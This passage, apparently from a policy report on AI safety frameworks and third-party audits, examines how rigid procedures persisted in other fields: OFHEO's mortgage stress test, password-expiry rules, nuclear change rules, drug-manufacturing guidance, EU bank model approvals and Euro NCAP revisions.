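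OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the general promise of outside audits. OpenAI's pilot with outside reviewers from METR and three other organisations began in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face incident. Reviewers of that kind could not have caused the framework to fall behind, and they started too late to show whether they would have noticed the problem.

Anthropic's year of delay shows that a framework can become hard to change even without an auditor. Critics only had to read the published policy and object to a retreat. An audit could have lengthened or shortened the delay. A compliance reviewer would have kept measuring the company against rules that its staff thought harmful. But a respected adequacy reviewer might have agreed in 2025 that the security work was too narrow, and Anthropic could then have fixed that part quickly, separately from the much more controversial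 decision to drop the pause.

An adequacy reviewer at OpenAI would have needed to ask why tests of hacking ability, run with safeguards turned down, got less monitoring than ordinary training. The tests were not on the list of protected activities, so a reviewer who worked only from that list might never have asked.

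## What happened where other industries' procedures were frozen?

In two cases outside AI, people kept using a procedure after it had become outdated. An American regulator kept testing two huge mortgage companies with the same statistical model until both collapsed in 2008. Organisations kept making people change their passwords every few months long after researchers had shown that this did little good. It is clear that auditors helped keep the procedure in place in the second case, but not in the first.

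### A stress test written into regulation

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans, so they needed enough capital to absorb the losses if many borrowers defaulted. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to set a capital requirement using a stress test, which estimates what a company would lose in very bad times.

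*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes how the test worked. Every quarter, OFHEO ran the companies' existing loans through a model that predicted how many borrowers would default or repay early over the next ten years. The model used facts such as the age of each loan and its size relative to the value of the house. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, and that interest rates would rise or fall sharply. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive all ten years, plus another 30% for management and operational problems.

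OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which came into force in 2002. Admirers called the test "state of the art", and three prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

But OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated those estimates. It also never added variables, although credit scores had become a standard part of lending and more borrowers were getting loans without fully documenting their income. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. Ten weeks after the last of those quarters ended, the government declared them insolvent and took control. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

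### What an updated model would have shown

Frame and colleagues ran the published model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so that any remaining error came from the model itself. It predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

Re-estimating the model every quarter using the previous seven years of data, which OFHEO could have done at the time, roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. A third version of the model added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices, and the last two helped the most.

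Finally, they ran the same loans through OFHEO's stress test with each version of the model, much like an overlap run. The law already required capital equal to 0.45% of guaranteed loans, so the test would have given a useful warning only if it predicted larger losses.

| Version of the model | First predicts losses | Predicted losses pass 0.45% | Predicted losses when the companies failed |
|---|---|---|---|
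| As published | Start of 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Start of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with new variables | End of 2006 | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

Re-estimating the model would therefore have given OFHEO a warning roughly nine months earlier. This is the best available measure of the harm from the freeze, and it is much smaller than one would infer from the $187.5 billion. The estimate is reconstructed from commercial data and covers only 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business.

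OFHEO's assumptions about house prices delayed its warning as much as the old model did. In its scenario, prices rose slightly for two and a half years and then fell to 11% below their peak, but actual prices fell by 18%. If OFHEO had kept the old model but assumed the actual fall, it would also have had its warning in the fourth quarter of 2007. With the best model and the actual fall, the warning would have come about two years before the collapse. Only the failure to re-estimate the model is a clear case of ossification, because OFHEO could have done that from existing data, whereas hardly anyone in 2006 foresaw how far prices would fall.

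The test also ignored any loans the companies would make later, a flaw that re-estimation would not have fixed. The omission was deliberate, and in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, advised OFHEO not to change it because predicting future loans would be too speculative. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

An earlier warning might not have saved the companies either. OFHEO would have had to make them raise a lot of capital quickly, lend less or charge more. Frame and colleagues think this could have made the financial crisis worse.

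### Why OFHEO did not update it

The 1992 law required OFHEO to make the rule through notice and comment, and to make the test specific enough for anyone with the data to run it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Its acting director told Congress that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to plan their capital and investors needed to be able to check the result. This openness later allowed Frame and colleagues to show how badly the model had performed. But it also meant that changing a single parameter could require new rulemaking, the burden McGarity had warned about.

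Frame and colleagues also blame lobbying. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its 2005 budget came with the condition that its director be replaced first. OFHEO's staff therefore had good reason not to propose a change that would make the companies hold more capital.

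Both explanations are inferences. Frame and colleagues do not say that OFHEO considered and then dropped a proposal to re-estimate the model. Despite the legal obstacle, OFHEO made technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, but it left the old parameters in place. This makes it more likely that politics or inertia mattered as well as the procedure.

OFHEO wrote and ran the test itself, so no outside auditor was involved. Frame and colleagues argue that having a fixed and fully public test turned the capital requirement into a compliance exercise. The companies had less reason to improve their own methods of measuring risk, and could take on risks that the model didn't capture well. An AI developer that knew exactly which tests its auditor would use could likewise take on risks that those tests captured poorly.

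### A cruder rule that worked better

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to meet a second capital requirement, which was even more rigid than the stress test. In the 1992 law, Congress set the minimum at 2.5% of the assets on a company's own balance sheet, plus 0.45% for loans it only guaranteed. The requirement had no model to update, and OFHEO had no power to set a different minimum.

This crude minimum consistently required more capital than the sophisticated stress test. From 2003 to 2007, the stress test required Freddie Mac to hold less than 2% of its assets as capital, while the minimum, including temporary surcharges, ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%. Under the stress test alone, Freddie Mac could have held at least a third less capital. The minimum also revealed a capital shortfall at Fannie Mae that the stress test barely detected. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts showed that it had fallen short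 of the minimum in 2002 and 2003, although in 2003 it had almost exactly what the stress test required.

The surcharges were the part of the requirement that the regulator could adjust. Both companies had a 30% surcharge because of their accounting problems, but the regulator cut it to 20% at the start of 2008, when house prices were already dropping. The cut may have been justified, since the surcharge was a response to bad accounting rather than to the housing market. Still, it weakened the requirement a few months before the collapse, while the part fixed by law stayed as strong as before.

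The fixed minimum was well placed to resist pressure because only Congress could change it. The companies could threaten their regulator's budget, and if the regulator had controlled the minimum, they might easily have persuaded it that an admired model made such a crude rule unnecessary. However, Frame and colleagues report no attempt to lower the minimum, so the case is better evidence that a rigid rule can be useful than that this one withstood pressure. Both companies still met the minimum shortly before they failed, so it was also too low.

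The rigid minimum and the out-of-date stress test were both frozen, but they failed differently. The stress test was presented as a precise measure of the companies' risk, and people trusted it for that reason. The minimum was not meant to measure risk, so changes in lending could not make it inaccurate in the same way. A fixed AI safeguard, such as a rule that every model above a certain size must have output filters, would similarly age better than a fixed test of what the model can do.

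### Changing passwords every 90 days

Organisations have long made people change their passwords every month or every few months. The US Defense Department published guidance on managing passwords in 1985, when computers were slow and cracking a password could take months, so a user who changed it regularly might stay ahead of an attacker. Regular changes should also lock out anyone who has stolen a password unnoticed.

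Forcing people to change their passwords stops a thief only if the thief can't guess the new password from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. The university gave them scrambled passwords from 10,374 accounts that were no longer in use. After cracking as many as they could, they had 7,752 accounts with a known old password and a later one to look for.

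They then wrote a program that made small changes to the old password, such as adding a digit, swapping one symbol for another or moving a block of letters. The most successful single change was to replace the first "1" with a "2".

If the attacker could make unlimited guesses, for example at a stolen file encrypted with the new password, the program broke 41% of the accounts, in less than three seconds each on average. Websites usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program still broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. People who had made small changes before tended to do so again, and the program could break 63% of their accounts with unlimited guesses.

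The sample leaves out many of the accounts with the strongest passwords, because Zhang and colleagues could not crack any of them. If the program had failed on every excluded account, its success rates would have been about 31% and 13%. Those rates are still high, given that forced changes are meant to keep a thief out. But at those rates, a forced change would have stopped this attack on most accounts, so the evidence shows a weak benefit rather than none.

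The drawbacks of forced password changes are harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people who often had to change their passwords wrote them down or chose very simple ones. They could not check this because they had no similar records from a system without forced changes. They also did not estimate the money or time these changes take. In a hypothetical company where 10,000 employees each spend five minutes changing a password four times a year, the changes would take up about 3,300 hours of work a year.

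### Fifteen years from evidence to prohibition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dropped regular password changes from its guidelines in 2017 after more than a year of public consultation, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords*. The new text said organisations "should not" require regular changes, which in NIST's terminology discourages the practice without prohibiting it.

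NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not" to "shall not" in its rule against requiring periodic password changes, so an organisation that requires them no longer conforms. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. NIST says the revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. The prohibition came 15 years after Zhang and colleagues published their results, even though NIST had no obvious interest in keeping the old practice.

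Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows in 2019. The settings had called for a change every 60 days, and before that every 90. Microsoft's *Security baseline (FINAL) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903* argues that a password doesn't need changing unless someone has stolen it, in which case 60 days is far too long to wait.

Microsoft also described how an audit can preserve an outdated procedure. It intended its recommended settings partly as guidance for auditors, who usually count how many of a company's settings differ from them. A company with much better protection, such as requiring a code from a phone as well as a password, might choose to let passwords last a year. Microsoft warned that such companies would "get dinged in an audit unnecessarily" and might have to return to the recommended 60 days.

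No law required companies to follow Microsoft's settings, so in this example the pressure came from the audit itself. The only evidence is Microsoft's general observation, with no count of how often this happened. But Microsoft was well placed to know how auditors used its settings, and it thought the problem serious enough to remove the recommended period instead of lengthening it.

The better protections were also harder to audit. Microsoft recommended phone codes and lists of banned passwords, but its settings file could not express them. An auditor who checked only that file could see whether a company's passwords expired after 60 days, but not whether it used these protections.

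Microsoft expected people to call the change a loosening, and insisted that removing a low-value setting did not lower its standards. Some readers still worried about what auditors would do. When Microsoft removed a different setting in the same release, one of them objected that auditors would ignore anything no longer on the list.

### How long the card industry kept the rule

Companies that handle payment cards must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and many hire an assessor to check that they do. According to Cloudaware, version 3.2.1 of the standard required people to change their passwords at least every 90 days. That version remained valid until 31 March 2024, according to SentinelPanda's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 what changed* (2026), though companies could switch to version 4.0 earlier. A company could therefore still be following the 90-day rule, with its assessor's approval, nearly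 seven years after NIST advised against it.

The current version of PCI DSS still requires password changes every 90 days, but only where a password is the sole proof of identity, according to the FAQ published by PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard. A company can avoid even these changes if it continually analyses the security of its accounts and adjusts access automatically. A company with password-only accounts must do this to conform to both PCI DSS and NIST's 2025 guidelines.

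The council had a reasonable argument for moving slowly. PCI SSC's *Can organizations use alternative password management methods to meet PCI DSS Requirement* warned companies not to pick out single recommendations from NIST's guidelines. Those guidelines also require, for example, that companies check new passwords against a list of common and stolen ones, and that a password used alone has at least 15 characters. A company that stopped regular changes and did nothing else would not meet the intent of either standard. The 90-day rule therefore prevented companies from dropping regular changes without adopting the rest of NIST's advice.

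But it also put the burden on companies that had adopted all of it. To request an exception, called a compensating control, they had to document their other protections and show that these dealt with the risk. A company with worse security could just set passwords to expire after 90 days, so the better method had the higher c in the model c + fL.

### An objective instead of a method

In version 4.0, the council added a more general way to depart from prescribed methods, called the "customized approach", after companies asked for more flexibility to use new techniques (PCI SSC, *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*). A company can now use a different method if it meets the requirement's stated objective. The objective of the password rule is that "an undetected compromised password/passphrase cannot be used indefinitely" (*8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are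 used as the only authentication factor*, from WithPCI's unofficial copy of the standard).

A company might search published lists of stolen passwords every night and lock any account whose password appears there. It would have to analyse the risks, explain how the search meets the objective, and show how it will make sure the search keeps working. According to PCI SSC's *The New Approach to Reporting*, the assessor then has to design a test for it. For example, the assessor could give a test account a password from one of the lists and see how long the account stays open. This would reveal more about the company's security than checking whether a setting is 90.

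According to WithPCI, the company and the assessor must agree that the new method fully meets the objective, and companies that assess themselves can't use the customized approach. An assessor who helped design a method can't also assess it. PCI SSC recommends the approach only for companies with strong risk management, including staff who can design, test and maintain their own protections.

Little is known about how many companies use it. In *Ace Your PCI DSS v4.0 Assessment*, a set of slides apparently from 2024, Glover wrote that it was "not used much so far". Glover managed assessments and had worked in the industry for 20 years, but this is one person's impression, without figures. It was also early. Glover mentioned that most companies were putting off even simple new requirements until the 2025 deadline, so few would have been looking for extra work. And a company that already uses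 phone codes everywhere no longer needs an alternative to the password rule.

The model would still predict low use. The customized approach allows better methods, but using one is still expensive because a company has to convince an assessor who has probably never seen it before. If AI developers get a similar option, the large ones could probably afford it, but many might still prefer the standard test.

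### What the two cases have in common

The causes of the two freezes were quite different, and audits were only one of them.

| Possible cause | Stress test | Password changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or official text | Strong: every parameter was in a regulation | Strong where PCI DSS applied |
| Audit | Little sign of it, as OFHEO ran its own test | Probably important, on Microsoft's account |
| Habit | Possible, but hard to separate from caution | Strong: the practice was 25 years old by 2010 |
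| Lobbying | Plausible, though inferred from the companies' power | No evidence |

In both cases, though, the rule prescribed a method as well as a goal. Congress wanted the mortgage companies to survive a crisis, but the regulation committed OFHEO to particular numbers estimated from old loans. The card industry wanted to stop thieves from using stolen passwords, but its standard required password changes every 90 days. AI developers' frameworks mostly avoid this problem by not naming their tests, but an auditor's detailed baseline could bring it back.

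Nobody had a clear duty to retire the method either. OFHEO had to run the stress test every quarter but had no deadline for re-estimating the model. An assessor had to confirm that a company's passwords expired, and could do this properly for years without asking whether expiry kept attackers out. NIST eventually changed its advice, but it had no authority over the card industry's standard.

Checking that people had followed the method was also much easier than finding out whether it worked. Anyone could compare a mortgage company's capital with the required amount, but only a severe fall in house prices would show whether that amount was enough. An auditor could read a password expiry setting in seconds, whereas a thief who guessed the next password might never be noticed. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have the same weakness, since nobody can wait for an attack to find out whether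 a biology test worked.

The government suspended the stress test as soon as it took over the companies, because the test had failed so visibly. Password expiry never failed in public, and NIST did not prohibit it until 2025. An outdated AI test that causes no disaster could stay in use for just as long, unless somebody has the job of checking whether it still measures anything.

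## How do other audited regimes let procedures change?

The payment card industry lets a company replace a prescribed method if an assessor agrees that the new one meets the same objective, but getting that agreement takes work. Regulators of nuclear plants, drug factories and banks try to require that kind of work only for the changes most likely to do harm. They let companies make many other changes on their own and report them, often afterwards. In car safety, the organisation that sets the tests also replaces them, on a timetable it publishes years ahead.

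### One change at a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its operator also keeps a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it should withstand. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, determines what the operator can change without asking the NRC. Its current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

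Suppose the report assumes that staff will close a certain valve within 10 minutes of a leak. The operator wants them to check the valve's label with a colleague first, so that nobody closes the wrong one, but they would then need 12 minutes. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The operator first checks whether a more specific rule covers the change, and whether the 10 minutes appear in the technical specifications, which are part of the licence. If they do, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC. If they don't, staff screen the change to see whether it affects anything the safety report relies on. Unlike a spelling correction, the change to the valve time needs further review, because the regulation counts assumed response times as part of the procedures.

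Staff then put the change through eight tests. The operator needs approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in any of these:

- the frequency of an accident
- the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- the consequences of an accident
- the consequences of a malfunction

A change also needs approval if it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or departs from the established method of calculating safety.

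The regulation does not define "minimal", but NRC staff and the industry agreed on a formula for consequences. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit, and the new total stays within a second guideline value.

Closing the valve later lets more radioactive gas escape. If the estimated dose rises from 10 units to 11 and the limit is 25, the change passes, because the operator may raise the dose by 1.5 units, a tenth of the 15-unit gap between the original dose and the limit. Staff write down their reasoning, and the operator includes a summary in a report to the NRC at least every 24 months. If the dose had risen to 12, the operator would have needed approval, even if the label check made the plant safer overall, because a change has to pass every test.

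The NRC's advisory committee thought the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification and asked how to manage a series of small increases. An operator that used up 10% of the remaining gap ten times would raise the dose from 10 to almost 20 without approval, unless the second guideline value stopped it first.

The test on calculation methods is the closest parallel to replacing an AI evaluation. An operator can alter part of an established method without approval if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. It needs approval if the altered method makes the plant look safer, or if it wants to switch to a different method that the NRC hasn't already approved for the same use. This prevents operators from picking whichever method makes the plant look safest, but it can also delay the use of a more accurate method that makes the plant look safer.

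In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed relaxing this test. An operator could change a method without approval if the NRC had already approved the operator's programme for validating that kind of method. The NRC would review how the operator decides that a calculation is credible, rather than each new calculation. It expects this to be especially useful for new reactor designs, which start with little operating data and would otherwise need repeated full reviews as data came in. Operators could also use a risk model to show that an increase in accident frequency was minimal, provided the NRC had accepted the model in an earlier application.

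The NRC took comments on the changes until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). It apparently had not adopted them by late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the presidential order behind the overhaul.

It is hard to say how well 50.59 works. The NRC's chairman said its regulations had "not kept pace with new technologies", and the NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. But the president had ordered the NRC to speed up licensing, so it had a reason to call its rules rigid. The estimate also covers many changes unrelated to 50.59.

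A rule that operators cannot change themselves provides better evidence of ossification. Commenters told the NRC that its quality assurance criteria had not been substantively updated since 1970 and did not explicitly address digital systems or software. Operators could revise their own quality programmes during those 56 years, but they still had to meet the same criteria.

### Arguments over what counts as a reduction

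Paragraphs (a), (p) and (q) of section 50.54, in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, also let operators change important plans without approval unless the change makes the plan weaker. Paragraph (a) covers the quality assurance programme and requires approval for a change that reduces the commitments the NRC has accepted. If the NRC has not replied within 60 days, the operator can treat the change as accepted. Paragraph (p) requires approval for a change that makes a security plan less effective, and paragraph (q) does the same for emergency plans.

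A reduction is harder to recognise in a plan than in a radiation dose. Suppose an emergency plan keeps 12 people on call, and the operator wants to keep only 10 because new software can do two people's work. The eCFR's parallel rule for newer reactors defines an emergency planning function as "a capability or resource" needed to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency. The operator could argue that the plant's capability would be unchanged. An inspector could reply that the plant would lose two people, who are a resource, and that the software might fail during the emergency itself.

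Operators and the NRC have had trouble agreeing on where to draw such lines. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997), Thompson asked the commissioners to let NRC staff consult on guidance for the rule, partly because industry practice differed from what the staff expected. The test at the time was whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC (1999) later replaced that term and began allowing minimal increases in risk.

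Emergency plans for nuclear plants caused similar trouble. The NRC (2009) issued a notice clarifying what "decrease in effectiveness" meant and how operators should evaluate their changes. It also told them to request a licence amendment for any change that needed approval, which the NRC had previously given by letter. An amendment is a more formal process in which opponents can ask for a hearing, so operators had a stronger reason to conclude that a change did not decrease effectiveness. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) later changed the term to "reduction in effectiveness" and added definitions.

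The NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* proposes dropping the test and letting operators make every change to an emergency plan without approval. They would report each change within 30 days, with a summary of their analysis, and keep the paperwork for inspectors until the licence ended. Nobody would have to decide in advance whether 10 people with software are as good as 12 without it. But if they were not, the plant would already be relying on the weaker plan when the NRC found out.

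California's law on AI frameworks has a similar gap, because it does not define the "material modification" that a developer has to justify. The nuclear rules suggest that a definition would help but would not settle every case. The NRC has had decades to refine its tests, and its inspectors know the plants, but people can still reasonably disagree about the software.

### Approving a drug company's plan in advance

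A drug company has to tell regulators how it makes and tests each medicine. To change the process, it may need approval in every country where it sells the medicine. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that getting approval worldwide for even a simple change could take more than five years.

Suppose a company that sells tablets in 80 countries finds a better way to dry them. If 70 countries approve the change within a year and the last ten take five years, the company has to run the old process alongside the new one for four more years, or stockpile tablets made the old way. If the new process would save €200,000 a year and running both would cost €300,000 a year, the company might reasonably keep the old one. Patients would lose out if the new process would also have made the tablets more consistent.

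PDA, another industry association, calls the differences between national rules a "disincentive" to making processes more robust, and says one change can take up to five years across all regions. Both associations represent people who wanted faster approvals, and both describe how long a change can take rather than the average. Neither figure measures how many improvements companies gave up.

An international guideline, ICH Q12 (*Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management*), is meant to reduce these delays. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, adopted it in November 2019, according to EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* (2019). The guideline took more than five years to write.

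Under ICH Q12, the company and the regulator first agree which details of the process are "established conditions", the legally binding details needed to assure the quality of the medicine. These might include the drying temperature, but probably not the brand of the dryer. The company can change other details within its own quality system without a submission to the regulator, though inspectors can look at the records.

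The reporting requirements for changes to established conditions also depend on risk. A risky change needs approval first, while a less risky one needs only a notification. *Now online*, a summary of the 2017 draft, explains that the company can propose how it will report changes to each condition, based on what it learned while developing the medicine. The regulator has to agree to the categories, so the company can't reclassify a dangerous change as harmless when it wants to make it.

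The guideline also lets a company get a plan approved before it has any results. This plan is called a post-approval change management protocol. The company with the tablets would describe the new drying process, the risks and the studies it will carry out. It might promise to make three batches and to go ahead only if they dissolve as quickly as the old tablets and contain no more than 0.1% impurities. The regulator reviews these conditions and decides how the company should report the change if it meets them. If the batches then pass, the company can make the change after a short notification instead of a full review. If they fail, it can't use the protocol to make the change.

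Setting the conditions first saves time if the company has several similar changes to make. Suppose a full review takes ten months and a notification takes one. Three separate reviews would take 30 months, but one review of a protocol covering all three changes, followed by three notifications, would take 13. Setting the conditions first also prevents the company from running five studies and reporting only the most favourable one, because the regulator already knows which study counts.

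*Post-Approval Change Management*, an article on the draft of ICH Q12, suggests that companies could handle most manufacturing and laboratory changes without prior approval. Neither this expectation nor the five-year figures, which describe the problem the guideline was meant to solve, show whether it worked. One respondent told the EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, that the guideline's central ideas were incompatible with existing law, and under the draft some of them could not take effect until regions revised their laws. The guideline also doesn't require one country to accept another's approval, so a company with 80 regulators may still have to wait for the slowest.

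### Why a bank needs permission to look safer

Large European banks can use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need. A model estimates, for example, how likely each borrower is to default. The bank uses these estimates to give risky loans more weight than safe ones, and the weighted total determines its required capital. A lower total lets the bank operate with less capital, which raises its profits but leaves less to absorb losses.

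The bank needs its supervisor's permission to use such a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), it needs further approval for some changes to the model, must give two months' notice of others, and can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

An annex lists the kinds of change that belong in each group. Numerical limits also apply to every kind of change. The bank needs approval if a change would lower the risk-weighted total by 1.5% for the whole bank, or by 15% for the loans that the model covers. It must give two months' notice if the total for those loans would fall by at least 5%.

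Suppose a bank has a risk-weighted total of €100 billion, and one of its models accounts for €8 billion of that. If none of the changes below is of a kind that the annex lists separately, the limits work like this:

| Change in the total | Share of the model's loans | Share of the whole bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by €0.3 billion | 3.75% | 0.3% | Report it afterwards |
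| Falls by €1 billion | 12.5% | 1% | Give two months' notice |
| Falls by €1.3 billion | 16.25% | 1.3% | Get approval |
| Rises by €1.3 billion | 16.25% | 1.3% | Report it afterwards |

The 1.5% limit matters most for models that cover a large part of the bank. If a model accounted for €40 billion, a 4% cut would remove €1.6 billion and need approval.

The bank has to calculate these percentages by applying the old and new models to the same loans at the same date. This legally required overlap run separates the effect of the new model from any real change in the borrowers, so the bank can't attribute a fall to safer borrowers.

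The limits apply to falls because a bank gains from a model that underestimates risk. If a new model wrongly adds €1.3 billion to the total, the bank needs more capital than it should, so its managers will want to find the mistake. They have much less reason to look for a mistake that removes €1.3 billion. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would update the rules but keep these limits. The authority argues that supervisors should generally review any large fall, and that it would be hard to justify skipping that review because the change was not on a list.

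Some changes need approval even if the total rises. A completely redesigned model might give almost the same total today but behave very differently in a recession, so the EBA wants to keep requiring approval for fundamental redesigns, such as a switch from a simple formula to a neural network. It would also require approval if a bank extended a model to new loans that were large compared with those the model already covers, because the model might not work well for them.

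The regulation has rules against some ways of avoiding approval. A bank may not split one large change into several small ones, and if it is unsure which group a change belongs to, it must choose the strictest one. But ten unrelated changes that each lowered the total for a model's loans by 4% would together lower it by about a third, without any of them reaching the 5% limit. The supervisor would see all ten in the yearly reports, though, and can intervene at any time.

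### When approvals hold up improvements

The EBA's proposal contains the clearest official admission in any of these industries that approval requirements have kept outdated methods in use. The EBA found that supervisors had too many changes to approve, which caused "undue delays" and hampered "timely model improvements". Banks and other respondents to its consultation said some approvals had taken several years. The EBA also acknowledged that the requests left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had noticed themselves.

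The EBA looked at past changes to see how many it could exempt. If approval had depended only on the numerical limits, about 70% fewer changes would have needed it over three years, because most approvals concerned changes that were on the list but did not lower the total by much. The EBA thought a 70% cut would go too far, partly because it would have exempted the redesigns that only matter in a recession. It also rejected lower numerical limits, because they would mostly have caught changes that did not need a review. The years it studied may be unrepresentative, since banks were repairing many of their models at the time.

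The draft would make it easier for banks to keep their models up to date. A bank that re-estimates a model by adding the latest year of data would normally only have to report the change afterwards, as long as the result stayed within the numerical limits. OFHEO might have needed new rulemaking to update its stress test in the same way.

The most relevant change for AI is to validation, the tests a bank uses to check whether its models work. Changes to these tests can currently need approval. Under the draft, a bank would have to give the supervisor two months' notice of a change that clearly made its checks more lenient, such as dropping a test without replacing it or lowering the pass mark. It could make its checks stricter and tell the supervisor later. In the model c + fL, this lowers c for improvements while keeping it higher for changes that loosen the checks.

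But the rule is easy to apply only when one set of checks is clearly stricter than the other. If a bank replaces one test with another, as a developer might replace biology questions with a laboratory exercise, it may be unclear whether the checks have become more lenient. The draft requires prior notice only for changes that "unequivocally" make the checks more lenient, so the bank could make an ambiguous change and report it afterwards.

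The EBA sent the draft to the European Commission in March 2026. The 2014 regulation was still in force in July, so there is no evidence yet on whether the new approach works.

### Car tests with an expiry date

Euro NCAP tests the safety of new cars, awards each model up to five stars, and has published results since 1997. It changes its tests every three years, as its *What's new from 2026?* explains. In November 2022 it published a roadmap with revisions planned for 2026, 2029 and 2032, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The detailed rules follow later. For example, the *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) came out in November 2025 for use from January 2026.

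Because of this schedule, everyone expects the tests to change. Euro NCAP doesn't have to persuade an auditor that the old tests are outdated, carmakers know years ahead that the tests will change, and a new test doesn't look suspicious. Carmakers also can't weaken the tests themselves, whereas in the other three systems companies propose changes to their own procedures.

The 2026 revision was large. Cars now get a separate score out of 100 for each of four stages: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in a crash, and what happens afterwards. A car must reach a minimum in every stage to earn its stars, according to autotrade.ie's *Updated Euro NCAP protocol to target post-crash safety of EV batteries*. To get five stars, it must also track the driver's eyes and head continuously, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP*. ETSC, a road safety group, welcomed the changes but pointed out that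 a voluntary rating is no substitute for legislation.

The drawback is that stars from different years mean different things. A car that earned four stars in 2026 might protect people better in a crash than one that earned five in 2025, but lose a star because it doesn't track the driver's eyes. A buyer who compared the stars could choose the car that is worse in a crash. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars tested under the new rules both got five stars. Carmakers may have prepared well, or the new rules may not be much harder, but two cars are too few to tell.

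Euro NCAP could link the old and new ratings by testing some 2025 cars again under the 2026 rules. This would be expensive because crash tests destroy cars. Most buyers also only need to compare cars that are on sale at the same time. Even without retesting, Auto Express reports that many existing tests have moved into the new categories, so an expert could compare results across years for a test that stayed the same, although the star ratings are not comparable.

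A published schedule also gives carmakers time to design for the test. They might make a car brake perfectly for a dummy in the exact position the rules describe but not for a dummy half a metre to the left. Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance told Auto Express that the organisation had been studying how sensitive its tests were to such small changes.

The schedule can make the tests more rigid between revisions. The rules of Euro NCAP's Australasian partner are "locked in for the next three years", according to Smy in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*. If a new kind of car revealed a serious gap in the tests after six months, the scheme would have to break its schedule or keep awarding stars without accounting for the problem.

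### The four systems compared

| | Who classifies a change | What triggers prior approval | How long it takes | Which error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The operator, in writing, with NRC inspection later | More than a minimal increase in risk, a less effective plan or an unapproved method | No wait if the change passes; 60 days at most for quality programmes | Small increases in risk, and delays to better methods that show less risk |
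| Drug factories | The company proposes categories and the regulator agrees | A high-risk change to an established condition | No wait for minor changes; up to five years for approval everywhere | Old processes staying in use |
| EU bank models | The bank, choosing the strictest group if in doubt | A fall of 1.5% or 15% in weighted risk, or a listed kind of change | Two months' notice for some changes; several years for some approvals | Models that overestimate risk, and slow improvements |
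| Car ratings | Euro NCAP, which owns the tests | None, as carmakers cannot change the tests | A revision every three years | Gaps in the tests between revisions, and stars that are not comparable |

Operators, drug companies and banks often decide for themselves which changes need review, although they benefit if a change escapes it. Regulators accept this because they can inspect the records and have the legal power to act on what they find, a power that an AI developer's own auditor lacks.

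The evidence on delay is also much better than the evidence on safety. The EBA and the drug industry associations describe years of waiting, but none of these sources measures the harm the approvals prevented. A supervisor who rejects a flawed bank model may prevent a loss that nobody will ever see. The complaints therefore don't show that regulators should require approval for fewer changes in general.

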